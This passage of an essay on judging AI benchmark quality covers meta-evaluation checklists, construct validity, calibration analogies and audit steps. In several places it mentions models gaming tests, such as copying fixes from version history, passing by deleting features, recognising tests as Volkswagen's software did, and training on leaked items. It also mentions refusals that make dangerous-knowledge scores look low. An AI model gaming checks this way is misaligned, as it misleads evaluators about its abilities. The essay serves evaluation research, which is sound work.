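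Three of those four standards belong to accuracy and none to utility, which is odd given how hard Stufflebeam had fought to keep utility first.

Take the developer whose model solved 80 of 100 programming tasks. Suppose it ran the model three times, published an interval, and asked a colleague to review the draft. Its report concludes that the model can repair the company's software without a human reviewer. If each checkpoint is worth one point, a checker might score three of the standards like this:

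| Standard | Checkpoints met | Points | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified conclusions and decisions | Answers the question; describes the procedure accurately; cites evidence; responds to a review of the draft | 4 | Fair |
| Reliable information | States the kind of reliability claimed; defines the unit of analysis; uses a grader with a good record; checks the marking for consistency; pilots the items; admits reliability problems; estimates their effect | 7 | Very Good |
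| Responsive and inclusive orientation | Identifies strengths; gives feedback during the work | 2 | Poor |

The evaluation fails because of the last row. The checkpoints it missed in that row include assessing the needs of a programme's customers, helping to ensure that everyone entitled to the service gets it, and exposing harmful practices. Some of these have a sensible counterpart in AI. For example, a checker could reasonably ask what programmers need from a repair tool. But a team that only wanted to compare two versions of its own model would also fail, for omitting things its evaluation didn't need.

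The claim about the human reviewer is a much worse fault, but the evaluation loses only one point for it, because limiting conclusions to the contexts studied is one of ten checkpoints and has the same weight as getting the draft reviewed. The evaluation is therefore rated Fair on its conclusions and passes this standard, though it should have failed.

Two careful checkers could also disagree about the middle row. Two of the checkpoints for reliable information, on training human scorers and comparing several observers, don't apply because this grader is a program. A checker who gives no credit for them will score 7, while one who gives full credit will score 9 and call the evaluation Excellent.

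Mistakes in the form leave even more to the checker's judgment. The number of checkpoints actually ranges from 5, for external meta-evaluation, to 14, for sound designs and analyses. If each checkpoint is worth one point, an evaluation that met all 5 for external meta-evaluation would be rated only Good on that standard. The form also calculates the utility percentage by dividing the total by 12, although the maximum is 32, so a perfect evaluation would score 267%. Any sensible checker will correct for this, but checkers may do so in different ways.

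Many checkers don't use the form at all. *Metaevaluation in Practice: Selection and Application of Criteria* compared 18 meta-evaluations and found that some checkers applied the committee's standards with a checklist, while others let their criteria emerge as they read. It concluded that evaluators don't share an understanding of how to do meta-evaluation. To find out whether checkers would agree if they all used the same form, someone would have to ask several of them to score the same evaluation independently.

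### Checklists for AI evaluations

Researchers have produced checklists for AI evaluations with much less negotiation. *BetterBench* (2024), which described itself as the first structured assessment of AI benchmark quality, has 46 criteria drawn from expert interviews and the literature. The criteria focus on what a benchmark's developers control. *BetterBench* assessed 24 benchmarks, 16 of them for large general-purpose models, and found wide differences in quality. Most did not report whether score differences were statistically significant, and their results were hard to replicate. *BetterBench* also offers developers a shorter checklist for minimum quality.

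The Agentic Benchmark Checklist is for tests in which a model acts as an agent, taking many steps and often using tools. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) starts from a definition and derives the checklist from it. An evaluation is rigorous if and only if two equivalences hold:

has the capability ⇔ succeeds at the task ⇔ receives a positive result

The first equivalence is task validity, which fails in the programming case if the model copies the repair from the version history. The second is outcome validity, which fails if the grader rejects a correct repair. Taken literally, the definition is too strict for any real benchmark, because one lucky guess breaks an equivalence. The checklist turns it into practical points drawn from popular agent benchmarks, software testing methods, and its creators' experience. A third part of the checklist covers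 reporting. Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, reduced the overestimation of performance by 33%.

In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a team applies this checklist to its own test of whether agents can improve on published scientific results. For task validity, the team reports that people verified the reproduced baselines and that the agent could not reach the held-out test data. For outcome validity, a separate agent computes each score, and an auditing agent, which the team had compared with human judgement, looks for cheating. The team names the lack of a baseline from human researchers as the main gap. Such self-assessment is useful to readers, but a team may overlook the same problems when assessing its work as it did when designing it. In this case, an earlier pilot study exposed the shortcuts that the final procedure blocks.

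Governments have been more cautious. In January 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American agency, published *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft of voluntary practices for such evaluations of language models. It covers defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The practices reflect NIST's work with leading American AI organisations and its research on measurement. NIST asked for comments on which practices were established and which were only emerging, so it was not claiming a settled consensus.

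In August NIST (2026) published another draft that goes in a different direction. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), it sets out a four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. Organisations would share a method for choosing what to measure, but their measurements would differ.

Nine countries and the European Union belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which published guidance for outside evaluators in July. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on NIST's January draft and treats marking a model's outputs separately from running the model. Under this guidance, evaluators should always mark different models' outputs in the same way, but how far they standardise prompts and settings should depend on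 their purpose. They should keep a prompt constant to test how well it works with several models, but if they want to know the most each model can do, using a prompt that suits one model may lead them to badly underestimate another.

*Evaluation Cards* drew on interviews with practitioners and the 730 recommendations it reviewed to create a format for reporting results, which covers an evaluation from design to publication and later maintenance. It then applied the format to about 102,000 published results on 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed for a rerun was missing, such as the limit on answer length. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation that the format calls for. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score.

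Some of those gaps may come from the format. For example, it has a field for a link to a preregistered plan, which was empty for every benchmark. The project also gathers many of its results from leaderboards and databases, so it may count a setting as missing when a developer reported it in a paper. Still, a shortage this large is unlikely to be an artefact, and readers who can't find the settings are little better off than if nobody had reported them.

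Fixed thresholds also cause problems. *Evaluation Cards* flags scores from different organisations that diverge by more than 5%, and it flagged 51.9% of the 181 groups of results it could compare. The threshold is the same for every benchmark and doesn't account for chance. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each of 100 items, two runs will differ by more than five points about a third of the time by chance alone.

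### What the lists disagree about

Stufflebeam's checklist gives a pass or a fail, and *BetterBench* scores benchmarks against its criteria. *Evaluation Cards* deliberately gives no grades, pass marks or rankings, and only shows readers what is missing. Its completeness score measures whether documentation exists, so a fully documented benchmark with an incorrect answer key would score well. Without grades, developers have less reason to resent the format. But *Evaluation Cards* also says that poor reporting leaves interpretation to the people least able to do it, and a card without a verdict still leaves them much of that work.

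The lists also differ on whether to cover work that outsiders can't see. *Evaluation Cards* leaves out pilot runs because they seldom appear in published material. Someone would have to enter them by hand, and people tend to abandon forms that require this. But the pilot was one of the most valuable checks in *Automating ML for Science*, so a list limited to what outsiders can verify may omit some of the most important work.

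Standards also conflict over openness. *Automating ML for Science* counts releasing its code and data towards good reporting, whereas NAAIMES notes that keeping questions or answers private reduces the risk that a model has trained on them. Releasing material also lets outsiders look for errors. Since both practices protect the score, no fixed rule about publication can be right for every benchmark.

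### Reasons to distrust a fixed list

The American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education, which supplied the Joint Committee's first members, also produced the best-known standards for psychological and educational tests. Their *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014) holds that nobody can determine whether a test is acceptable by using a checklist, and that a test need not literally satisfy every standard. Professionals have to judge how well the test meets the intent of each standard, whether meeting it is feasible, and what other tests are available. Those judgements depend on what the test is used for.

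Scriven reports a related warning from the evaluator Jane Davidson that people can apply checklists ritualistically. The developer in the programming case could gain another point for its conclusions by adding a stock paragraph on limitations. A checker following the form would have to award the point even if readers learned nothing from the paragraph.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI cannot have a single, uniform standard of rigour because the field draws on disciplines with different aims, from statistics to philosophy. Nguyen also takes up a distinction between two kinds of reproducibility. One is getting similar numbers after reimplementing a method, and the other is reaching the same conclusion after varying the set-up. An evaluation could do well on one and badly on the other, so two people checking it against the same written standard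 of "reproducibility" may be testing different things.

Evidence suggests that people don't fully know their criteria until they start grading, which is a bigger problem for a fixed list. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) gave nine practitioners a tool for writing criteria and building LLM judges. As the participants graded outputs, they added new criteria and reinterpreted existing ones, which the paper calls "criteria drift". People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out those criteria partly by grading, and some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs the participants had seen.

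The study was small, and it concerned criteria for a model's outputs, not for whole evaluations. It also doesn't show that the later criteria were better, since a grader who keeps seeing the same fault may get used to it. But its finding fits common experience, and drift can distort a score even when the new rule is an improvement. Suppose a person marking the 100 repairs notices halfway through that some of them pass only because the model deleted a feature. Ten of the 80 passes are like this, five in each half. The old rule gives a score of 80 and the new one gives 70. If she changes the rule without re-marking the first half, she gets 75, which is wrong under both rules.

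NAAIMES allows evaluators to refine a marking scheme after seeing early outputs, provided that they document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. Since it also calls for comparable marking, they would have to re-mark the earlier outputs under the final scheme. The same criteria would then apply to every output, even though they changed during the evaluation.

Events can also change criteria. After poorly contained tests harmed outside organisations in 2026, American agencies issued ten voluntary practices, including confirming containment before agents resume work, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The closest item in Stufflebeam's checklist is "Do no harm", which falls under a standard about the rights of human subjects. People writing standards for school programmes had no reason to consider that a test might break into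 another organisation's computers.

### Evaluations in place of standards

In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (*Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, 2026), Abdu and Jacobs object to companies and governments talking about evaluations as if they were standards. They use NIST's definition of a standard as an agreed way to carry out a technical process, developed by experts and typically approved by a recognised professional body. In other industries, people agree on a standard and then evaluate whether products meet it. In AI the evaluations come first, often from the companies that sell the products, and treating them as standards gives them the authority of an agreement that nobody has reached. Because there is little consensus about which benchmark suits which purpose, a company can also choose the benchmarks that serve it best.

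The argument about order is persuasive. If a developer designs and runs its own safety test, a pass shows that the model met the developer's own idea of safety. Some of the evidence about motives is weaker. Abdu and Jacobs cite US Senate testimony in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the science of testing AI was far less developed than that of testing cars and aeroplanes, and asked for funding to improve it. They read this as a case for delaying regulation. The testimony could have that effect, but in the passage they quote, Amodei asks for the money so that a testing and auditing regime will work.

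They don't think making evaluations more like standards would be enough, because private interests have captured standards too. Since about the 1980s, small groups of firms have sped up standard-setting by leaving out many of the people it affects. They therefore want policymakers to ensure that standards are agreed before evaluations, and that experts in the relevant harms and representatives of the public help agree them.

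This requires more than the Joint Committee's definition, under which only those whose work is at stake have to agree. AI developers could satisfy that definition by writing the standards for their own evaluations. The committee's practice was better than its definition, since it gave users as many seats as specialists and a veto each. None of the AI lists had a similar arrangement. *BetterBench* interviewed experts, and NIST invited comments from anyone but said it did not plan to publish them. Outsiders may find it hard to tell whose objections changed the text.

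Criteria drift makes it difficult to complete a standard before running any evaluations. If people discover some of their criteria by grading, a committee that works this way will miss some of them. It could instead agree on a provisional standard, try it on real evaluations and revise it before anyone has to comply. The Joint Committee's field trials served this purpose.

### Minimum requirements and overall quality

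The objections to fixed lists apply mainly to using them to judge an evaluation's overall quality. That judgment requires weighing one merit against another, and the weights depend on the use. Suppose one evaluation has 500 short tasks with an automatic grader, and another has 20 real repair jobs that engineers read closely. A checker gives the first 9 out of 10 for precision and 4 for realism, and the second 5 and 8. With equal weights, both average 6.5. Someone who wants to rank similar models might give precision a weight of 0.7, and the first evaluation would then win by 7.5 to 5.9. Someone deciding whether to stop using a human reviewer might give realism the 0.7, and the second would win by 7.1 to 5.5. Neither person has made a mistake, but a form with fixed weights would suit at most one of them.

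A minimum requirement works differently, because no amount of merit elsewhere makes up for failing it. Both of these evaluations need a correct answer key, and both should keep the answers out of the model's reach, mark every output by the same rule, and record how many attempts the model had. A requirement can reasonably apply to every evaluation if breaking it would never serve a legitimate purpose better. Containment is one such requirement, because evaluators learn nothing more about a model by letting it damage other people's computers. Publishing all the items shouldn't be required of every evaluation, because secrecy sometimes keeps scores valid. A better rule would require evaluators either to publish the items or to explain why they haven't and let someone independent inspect them.

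Stufflebeam's checklist already combines the two approaches. An evaluation can fail on any one of four standards, and everything else is judged by totals. The weakness in the programming case was that the minimum applied to a score band, not to the checkpoint that mattered. A checker could fix this by failing any evaluation whose conclusion goes beyond the contexts it studied, regardless of its other points.

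Even a minimum standard that applies to every evaluation may have to change over time, and containment is an example. Committees can handle this by publishing dated editions. A checker then states which edition she used, and nobody faults a 2024 benchmark for ignoring a 2026 rule. But a reader making a decision today would still want to know whether the old benchmark meets the current rule.

People are more likely to agree on a verdict when the requirement is narrow. Two checkers will seldom disagree about whether a report gives the number of attempts. Two reviewers also agreed closely when they sorted the recommendations for *Evaluation Cards* into categories. For categories that allowed a single label, Cohen's kappa was between 0.865 and 0.895, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Sorting is easier than judging quality, but the result suggests that people can apply narrow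 written criteria consistently. However, such criteria also reveal the least about a report's quality, since even a worthless report can give the number of attempts.

Broader requirements are harder to apply uniformly. NAAIMES points out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, the test must be free of flaws that would distort its result, the result must hold outside the test, and others must be able to reproduce it. The wording is the same for every developer who follows the code, but a checker can't tell from it whether success on 100 short programs holds for a company's old and tangled software. She needs evidence of how the model performs on that software.

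## Testing whether a benchmark measures what it claims

A developer who scores a model on 100 short programs and then lets it repair a company's software without a reviewer is making several inferences from the score. Specialists in educational testing have long treated validation as checking such inferences, and AI researchers have recently borrowed their methods.

### From a score to a decision

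The psychologist Samuel Messick argued in his chapter "Validity" (1989) that people need to validate the conclusions they draw from a test score and the actions they base on it. Center for Assessment's *Living in a Post Validity World* (2021) treats the chapter as the dividing line between older and newer ideas of validity. Messick described two main ways a test can go wrong. It can leave out part of the construct it is meant to measure, as a programming test does if it contains no large programs. Its scores can also depend on something outside the construct, such as a model's ability to format its answers as required.

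Michael Kane, another specialist in testing, proposed writing out every inference between the score and its use, along with what each one assumes, and then testing the doubtful assumptions. For the claim that the model can repair the company's software without a human reviewer, the argument runs:

1. Scoring: the model repaired 80 of the 100 programs. This assumes that the grader accepts good repairs and rejects bad ones.
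2. Generalisation: it would repair about 80% of all tasks of this kind. This assumes that the 100 items are a fair sample.
3. Extrapolation: it would repair about 80% of the faults in the company's software. This assumes that the size and age of the code, and the vagueness of users' complaints, make little difference.
4. Decision: the company can do without a reviewer. This assumes that it can live with the remaining errors.

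The extrapolation is the obvious weak point, but the decision could be wrong even if every earlier step were correct. A company with 1,000 faults a month would put about 200 bad repairs into use each month.

The same benchmark may be adequate for choosing between two models that will suggest repairs to programmers, who check each suggestion. For that choice, the benchmark only has to rank the models correctly. If the grader wrongly rejects five good repairs from each model, true scores of 85 and 75 come out as 80 and 70. Both scores are too low, but the company still picks the better model.

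Denny Borsboom and colleagues rejected the view that validity depends on use. They argued in 2004 that a test is valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Their definition usefully focuses on what produces a score, which can remain vague in an elaborate argument. But it doesn't help the company decide about its reviewer, and it requires programming ability to be a real attribute, which is one of the points in doubt.

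### Narrow claims and broad claims

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, adapt this approach to AI. They distinguish constructs from criteria, which one can measure directly, such as accuracy on the problems in a particular textbook. They think that solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, is reasonable evidence that a system can solve linear algebra problems from a textbook, but weak evidence that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. The wider the gap between what someone measured and what they claim, the more evidence they need.

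The example is slightly flawed, because pupils can solve olympiad problems without university mathematics. Even the narrow claim would need to be tested on some of the textbook's problems. That test would take little work, but it is hard to say what evidence would settle the claim about expert reasoning.

The framework covers five kinds of validity. For the programming claim, they lead to questions like these:

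| Kind of validity | Question about the programming claim |
|---|---|
| Content | Do the 100 items cover the kinds of fault found in the company's software? |
| Criterion | Do higher-scoring models also do better on a measure the company already trusts, such as repairs that last six months? |
| Construct | Do the scores depend on programming ability and on little else? |
| External | Does the result hold for other programming languages and larger programs? |
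| Consequential | What happens to the company and its customers when it relies on the score? |

Salaudeen and colleagues don't expect one benchmark to meet every criterion. They object to discarding a measurement just because it fails to capture the construct it was designed for, since it may still support a narrower claim. This is sensible advice, though it leaves evaluators to judge how far a claim goes beyond what was measured and how much evidence is enough to support it.

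Often nobody has clearly defined the construct. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, separate four levels: a background concept, a systematized concept, a measurement instrument and the measurements themselves. In the programming case, the background concept is the loose idea of being good at programming. A systematized concept might be the ability to correct a single fault in a short program, given an accurate description, without changing anything else the program does. The 100 items and their grader are the instrument, and the marks are the measurements. Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Two teams can then build tests of "programming ability" that measure different things without either team making an identifiable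 mistake.

Bean and colleagues found in their review that 78.2% of benchmarks came with a definition of what they measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the benchmarks came with any evidence of construct validity, and that count is generous because it includes benchmarks whose creators merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Just 31.2% were compared with a more realistic setting, which is the evidence needed to extrapolate beyond the test.

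These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the articles and agreed only moderately (mean kappa of 0.524). The review also left out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review.

Bean and colleagues' examples include AIME and GSM8K. AIME is an American mathematics contest that bans calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on AIME questions is therefore weak evidence of how it handles large numbers. GSM8K consists of school mathematics word problems, and Bean and colleagues judge it generally valid for that subject. They are more doubtful about treating its scores as evidence of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

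### Convergent and discriminant evidence

If two benchmarks measure the same construct, models that do well on one should usually do well on the other, which is called convergent evidence. Benchmarks of different constructs should agree less, which is called discriminant evidence. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced a way to examine both kinds of evidence together, by measuring every construct with every method and putting the correlations in one table.

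Researchers often use Spearman's correlation, which compares how two benchmarks rank the same models. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. With n models and no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. For example, if one benchmark ranks five models 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

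Here are invented correlations for two constructs, programming and medical knowledge. Each construct has two benchmarks, one multiple-choice and one with written answers graded by an LLM judge.

| | Programming, choice | Programming, written | Medicine, choice | Medicine, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, choice | 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Programming, written | 0.80 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
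| Medicine, choice | 0.40 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Medicine, written | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 1 |

This is a good result because the pairs that share a construct correlate at 0.80 and 0.75, well above all the other pairs. Sharing a format raises the correlation a little, from 0.25 to 0.40 or 0.45. If the two programming benchmarks had correlated at 0.40 and the two multiple-choice benchmarks at 0.80, the scores would mostly have reflected how well models handle multiple choice.

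The correlations in a table like this can't show whether a benchmark's scores are too high or too low overall. If one programming benchmark gave every model 30 points too many, all the correlations would stay the same. Correlations can therefore support a claim that one model is better than another, but not that a model is good enough to work without a reviewer.

### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

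*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, September 2026) is the largest study of this kind so far by number of benchmarks. It tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety, using at most 1,000 items from each.

To decide which benchmarks should agree, they noted what each benchmark's creators said it measured and gave similar descriptions a shared label. For instance, they put both "safety discrimination capabilities" and "content safety" under "safety detection". They used the existing category for any benchmark already categorised in HELM, an earlier collection of benchmarks, and grouped the rest themselves. This produced four capability labels, such as reasoning and knowledge, and seven safety labels, such as bias and refusal.

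They then dropped eight benchmarks. On four, the best model was hardly ahead of the median one. On another four, their ranking of three models disagreed with HELM's, apparently because models were losing marks over the format of their answers. The remaining 48 gave these results:

| Comparison of Spearman correlations | Result |
|---|---|
| Average within capability labels minus average within safety labels | +0.29 |
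| Average within capability labels minus average between them, leaving out summarisation | 0.00 |
| Refusing harmful requests against answering harmless ones | −0.42 |
| Same bias benchmark with different groups (such as race and gender) minus different bias benchmarks with the same group | +0.72 |

Capability benchmarks with the same label usually ranked models similarly. But two reasoning benchmarks agreed no more closely than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark did, so the capability benchmarks showed convergent validity without discriminant validity. Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models differently, and for refusal, bias and safety detection, many correlations were close to zero or negative.

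An analysis of individual items pointed the same way. It used a standard model from psychometrics in which the probability that model m gets item i right is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θₘ − bᵢ))),

where θₘ is the model's ability and bᵢ the item's difficulty. Desai and colleagues fitted this to pairs of benchmarks, once with a single θ for both and once with a separate θ for each, and compared how well the two versions predicted answers they had held back. Their measure was AUC, the chance that a right answer gets a higher predicted probability than a wrong one. Separate abilities improved AUC by 0.012 on average for capability benchmarks with the same label and by 0.032 for safety benchmarks. The largest improvement was 0.062, for refusal paired with over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). Researchers created over-refusal benchmarks precisely because refusal benchmarks miss that fault, so the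 method does detect a difference where there ought to be one.

The study also raised doubts about particular benchmarks, including BBQ, a test of social bias. In one item, the model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). This matters because BBQ was the only bias benchmark reported with the releases of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

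Other findings are less secure. A regression suggested that sharing an LLM judge predicts agreement between benchmarks better than sharing a label. But every benchmark with an LLM judge in that analysis was a refusal benchmark, and only one refusal benchmark had no LLM judge, so the data can hardly separate the effect of the judge from that of the label. The comparison of bias benchmarks is better evidence that design matters, because all of those benchmarks target the same construct.

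The benchmarks may also have failed to distinguish reasoning from knowledge because of the choice of models. These ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, and large models tend to do better at everything. In the same way, shoe size and reading ability correlate strongly among children aged 5 to 15 because both increase with age. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove the effect of general ability and suggest doing so in future. So far, their result shows that these benchmarks can't separate reasoning from knowledge across a very mixed set of models, but not that the two are the same thing.

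The safety result is ambiguous for a different reason. The label "unsafe behaviour" covers both hazardous knowledge and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and there is little reason to expect one to predict the other. A weak correlation may mean that a benchmark is poor, the label is too broad, or the construct has several independent parts. The paper explicitly does not interpret the weak correlation as evidence of poor construction. The main pattern is at least fairly stable. The gap, 0.29 overall, was 0.21 among models released before October 2024 and 0.38 among later ones.

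### When benchmarks vouch for each other

Social scientists traditionally compare a new test with one that has already been validated. Desai and colleagues point out that few AI benchmarks, if any, have been validated, so they compared each benchmark with its whole group. This protects against one bad comparison but not against a fault that most of the group shares.

Strong agreement between two benchmarks can hide a serious fault that they share. Suppose both are meant to measure programming ability, but only 20% of the variation in each one's scores comes from that ability, while 60% comes from skill at multiple choice and 20% from chance, all independent of each other. The benchmarks correlate with each other at 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, but each correlates with programming ability at only √0.2, or about 0.45.

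The problem is sharper when a new benchmark is judged by its agreement with a reference ranking of models. *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) had language models write about 16,700 test items and checked, among other things, whether the new tests ranked models in the same order as the original human-made benchmarks or the combined results of the generated ones. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If the original benchmark ranked two models wrongly, a new one that ranked them correctly would get a lower score. *BenchBench* doesn't rely on agreement alone. It also looked for broken items and had two people audit about 150 of them.

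Coherentists would say that agreement between benchmarks is still some evidence that they measure what they claim, and it is if the benchmarks have different authors, formats and graders. Evidence that doesn't come from benchmarks is better. The company could let the model repair real faults for a month, with the reviewer still checking its work, and count how many repairs she has to undo. She could be wrong too, but she is unlikely to make the same errors as a multiple-choice test.

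### How people came to trust thermometers

Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004) how the first makers of thermometers coped with the same difficulty.

People first judged temperature by touch. Early instruments showed only whether one thing was hotter than another, and people accepted them because they mostly agreed with touch. Later, people trusted the instruments over touch when the two disagreed. Lukewarm water feels warm to a hand that has been in cold water and cool to a hand that has been in hot water, but the instrument gives a single reading.

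Thermometer makers needed temperatures that stayed the same to put numbers on a scale. Boiling water was less steady than they had hoped, because its temperature varied with the vessel. In 1777, a Royal Society committee led by Henry Cavendish recommended using the steam above the water instead.

Fixing both ends of the temperature scale didn't determine the readings in between. When a mercury thermometer reads 50 degrees, an alcohol one that agrees with it at 0 and 100 reads about 44. Finding out which fluid expands evenly would require already knowing the temperature. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault made progress without that knowledge by requiring only that thermometers of one type agree with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, but thermometers containing air at different densities agreed closely, so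 he preferred air. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature through the theory of heat, and physicists used his definition to correct the air thermometer.

Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. At each stage, people start from a system that nobody has fully justified, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. He regards this as a kind of coherentism that allows for progress. Regnault's test could rule out a bad type of thermometer, but it couldn't prove that a type was accurate, because thermometers of the same type can all be wrong in the same way.

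### Where a chain of calibrations ends

A workshop can send its thermometer to a laboratory, which compares it with a better one that a national institute has compared with its own standard. Metrologists, who study measurement, call a result traceable if an unbroken, documented chain of such comparisons connects it to a reference, with a stated uncertainty at each link. If the uncertainties are independent and equal to 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 degrees, the total is √(0.01² + 0.03² + 0.1²), or about 0.105 degrees, almost all of it from the last link, in the workshop.

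The chain ends in an agreed definition. Until 2019 the kilogram was defined as the mass of a metal cylinder near Paris. Over about a century, the masses of the cylinder and its official copies diverged by some 50 micrograms, but the cylinder's mass was still exactly one kilogram by definition. The kilogram and the kelvin are now defined by agreed values for constants of nature. Although a definition can't be false, a laboratory can apply it badly, so national institutes regularly measure the same objects and compare results.

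Some of this carries over to AI. Evaluators also begin with rough judgements that few people dispute, such as that a model that can't write a loop is worse at programming than one that repairs large programs. They can reject benchmarks that contradict these judgements and use the rest to compare models whose abilities are closer. They could copy Regnault by having several teams write programming benchmarks to the same specification and checking whether the results agree. Different organisations can also run the same model on the same benchmark, as laboratories do with thermometers, although this only tests whether they follow the procedure the same way.

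The comparison fails because evaluators have no agreed definition of programming ability. A committee could create one by defining it as whatever a certain set of 1,000 items measures, much as the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in 1923 that intelligence is what the tests test. That would end the chain, but few people would care about the result. The cylinder near Paris that defined the kilogram was useful because well-tested laws connect mass to many other things, so a weight measured in one place allowed predictions about machines and chemical reactions elsewhere. No such laws connect a score on 1,000 short programs to work on a company's software.

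Unlike the boiling point of water, models also change in response to tests. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, argue that AI evaluations belong to the same system as the models they assess and lose their meaning as developers optimise for them. They compare this with Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran. They also note OpenAI's disclosure that parts of several standard benchmarks were in GPT-4's training data. Similarly, Bean and colleagues report that models do markedly worse on new questions resembling GSM8K's than on the originals.

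Gasser and colleagues overstate the case when they write that models incorporate the lessons of an evaluation while it is going on. Models normally adapt afterwards, when developers train the next version or choose which version to keep. Secret or freshly written items can therefore still help, and the article regards them as necessary but not sufficient. It proposes that benchmarks expire unless somebody revalidates them. This fits epistemic iteration well, but AI benchmarks have to be improved faster than models adapt to them, whereas physicists had decades to improve their measurements of heat, which didn't change in the meantime.

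### What a low score means

Even a single result can be hard to interpret. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves with large aluminium bars. Other groups built similar detectors and found nothing. A good detector would pick up the waves if enough of them reached the Earth, but physicists disagreed about whether enough did. They needed a good detector to find the right result, but had to know the right result to tell whether a detector was good. The British sociologist Harry Collins called this problem the experimenter's regress in *Changing Order* (1985). He concluded that experiments alone couldn't end the dispute, and that physicists ended it partly by judging who was competent and credible.

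The philosopher Allan Franklin replied that Weber's critics had ordinary good reasons. For example, Weber had reported signals that reached his detector and another laboratory's at the same moment, but he had confused two time zones, and the recordings were hours apart. Nobody needed to know whether gravitational waves existed to see that something was wrong with an analysis that found matches there. (Physicists also fed artificial pulses into their detectors, and such known-answer tests are another way out of the regress.)

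The regress begins when, for example, an AI model scores 5% on a difficult programming benchmark. The score alone doesn't show whether the model is unable to program or the benchmark is faulty, so people will choose an explanation based on whether they trust the benchmark or the model.

Desai and colleagues found that Llama 2 70B didn't produce a single answer the grader could score on Dyck, a benchmark about matching brackets. They noticed the problem because their ranking of models disagreed with HELM's, although the disagreement alone could have meant that HELM was wrong. They then read the outputs and found that the set-up limited answers to 25 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), which is too few for a model that writes an explanation before answering. They could identify this fault without assuming how good Llama was at matching brackets.

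A low score is especially easy to misread when it would be reassuring. WMDP is a multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge that could help someone make weapons. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 WMDP questions, and each refusal counted as a wrong answer. The model could therefore have scored at most 33.4%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Such a score would not show that the model lacks this knowledge, because it also depends on what the model is willing to say. A user who got around the refusals might get much better answers.

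Low scores can also hide abilities that appear only occasionally. A model that solves a task on 2% of attempts will usually fail a single trial, but it has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. This may not matter to a company that wants dependable repairs, but it matters a great deal when an attacker is trying to break into a computer and needs to succeed only once. A developer who wants to show that a model can't do something therefore has to show that the model had enough attempts, that it was really trying, and that the grader would have recognised a success.

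## Auditing the questions, the scoring and the test set-up

Benchmark auditors give the grader a successful answer to see whether it recognises it, which is the simplest way to check. They also work through the questions and examine the software the model ran in. In 2026, such audits led OpenAI to move away from two well-known coding benchmarks within five months.

### The steps of an audit

An auditor who wanted to check the score of 80 on the 100 programming tasks could proceed like this:

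1. Draw a random sample of items, some from the 80 that the model passed and some from the 20 that it failed.
2. Have two programmers repair each sampled program without seeing the answer key, then compare their repairs with the key and with each other.
3. Put two known cases through the grader: a trivial agent that does nothing, which should fail every item, and a correct reference solution, which should pass every item.
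4. Read the transcripts, which record everything the model did, to see how it passed or why it failed.
5. Search for leaked answers, both in what the model remembers from training and in the files it could open during the test.
6. Run the model again with another scaffold, a longer time limit or more attempts.
7. Publish the corrected items and the corrected score.

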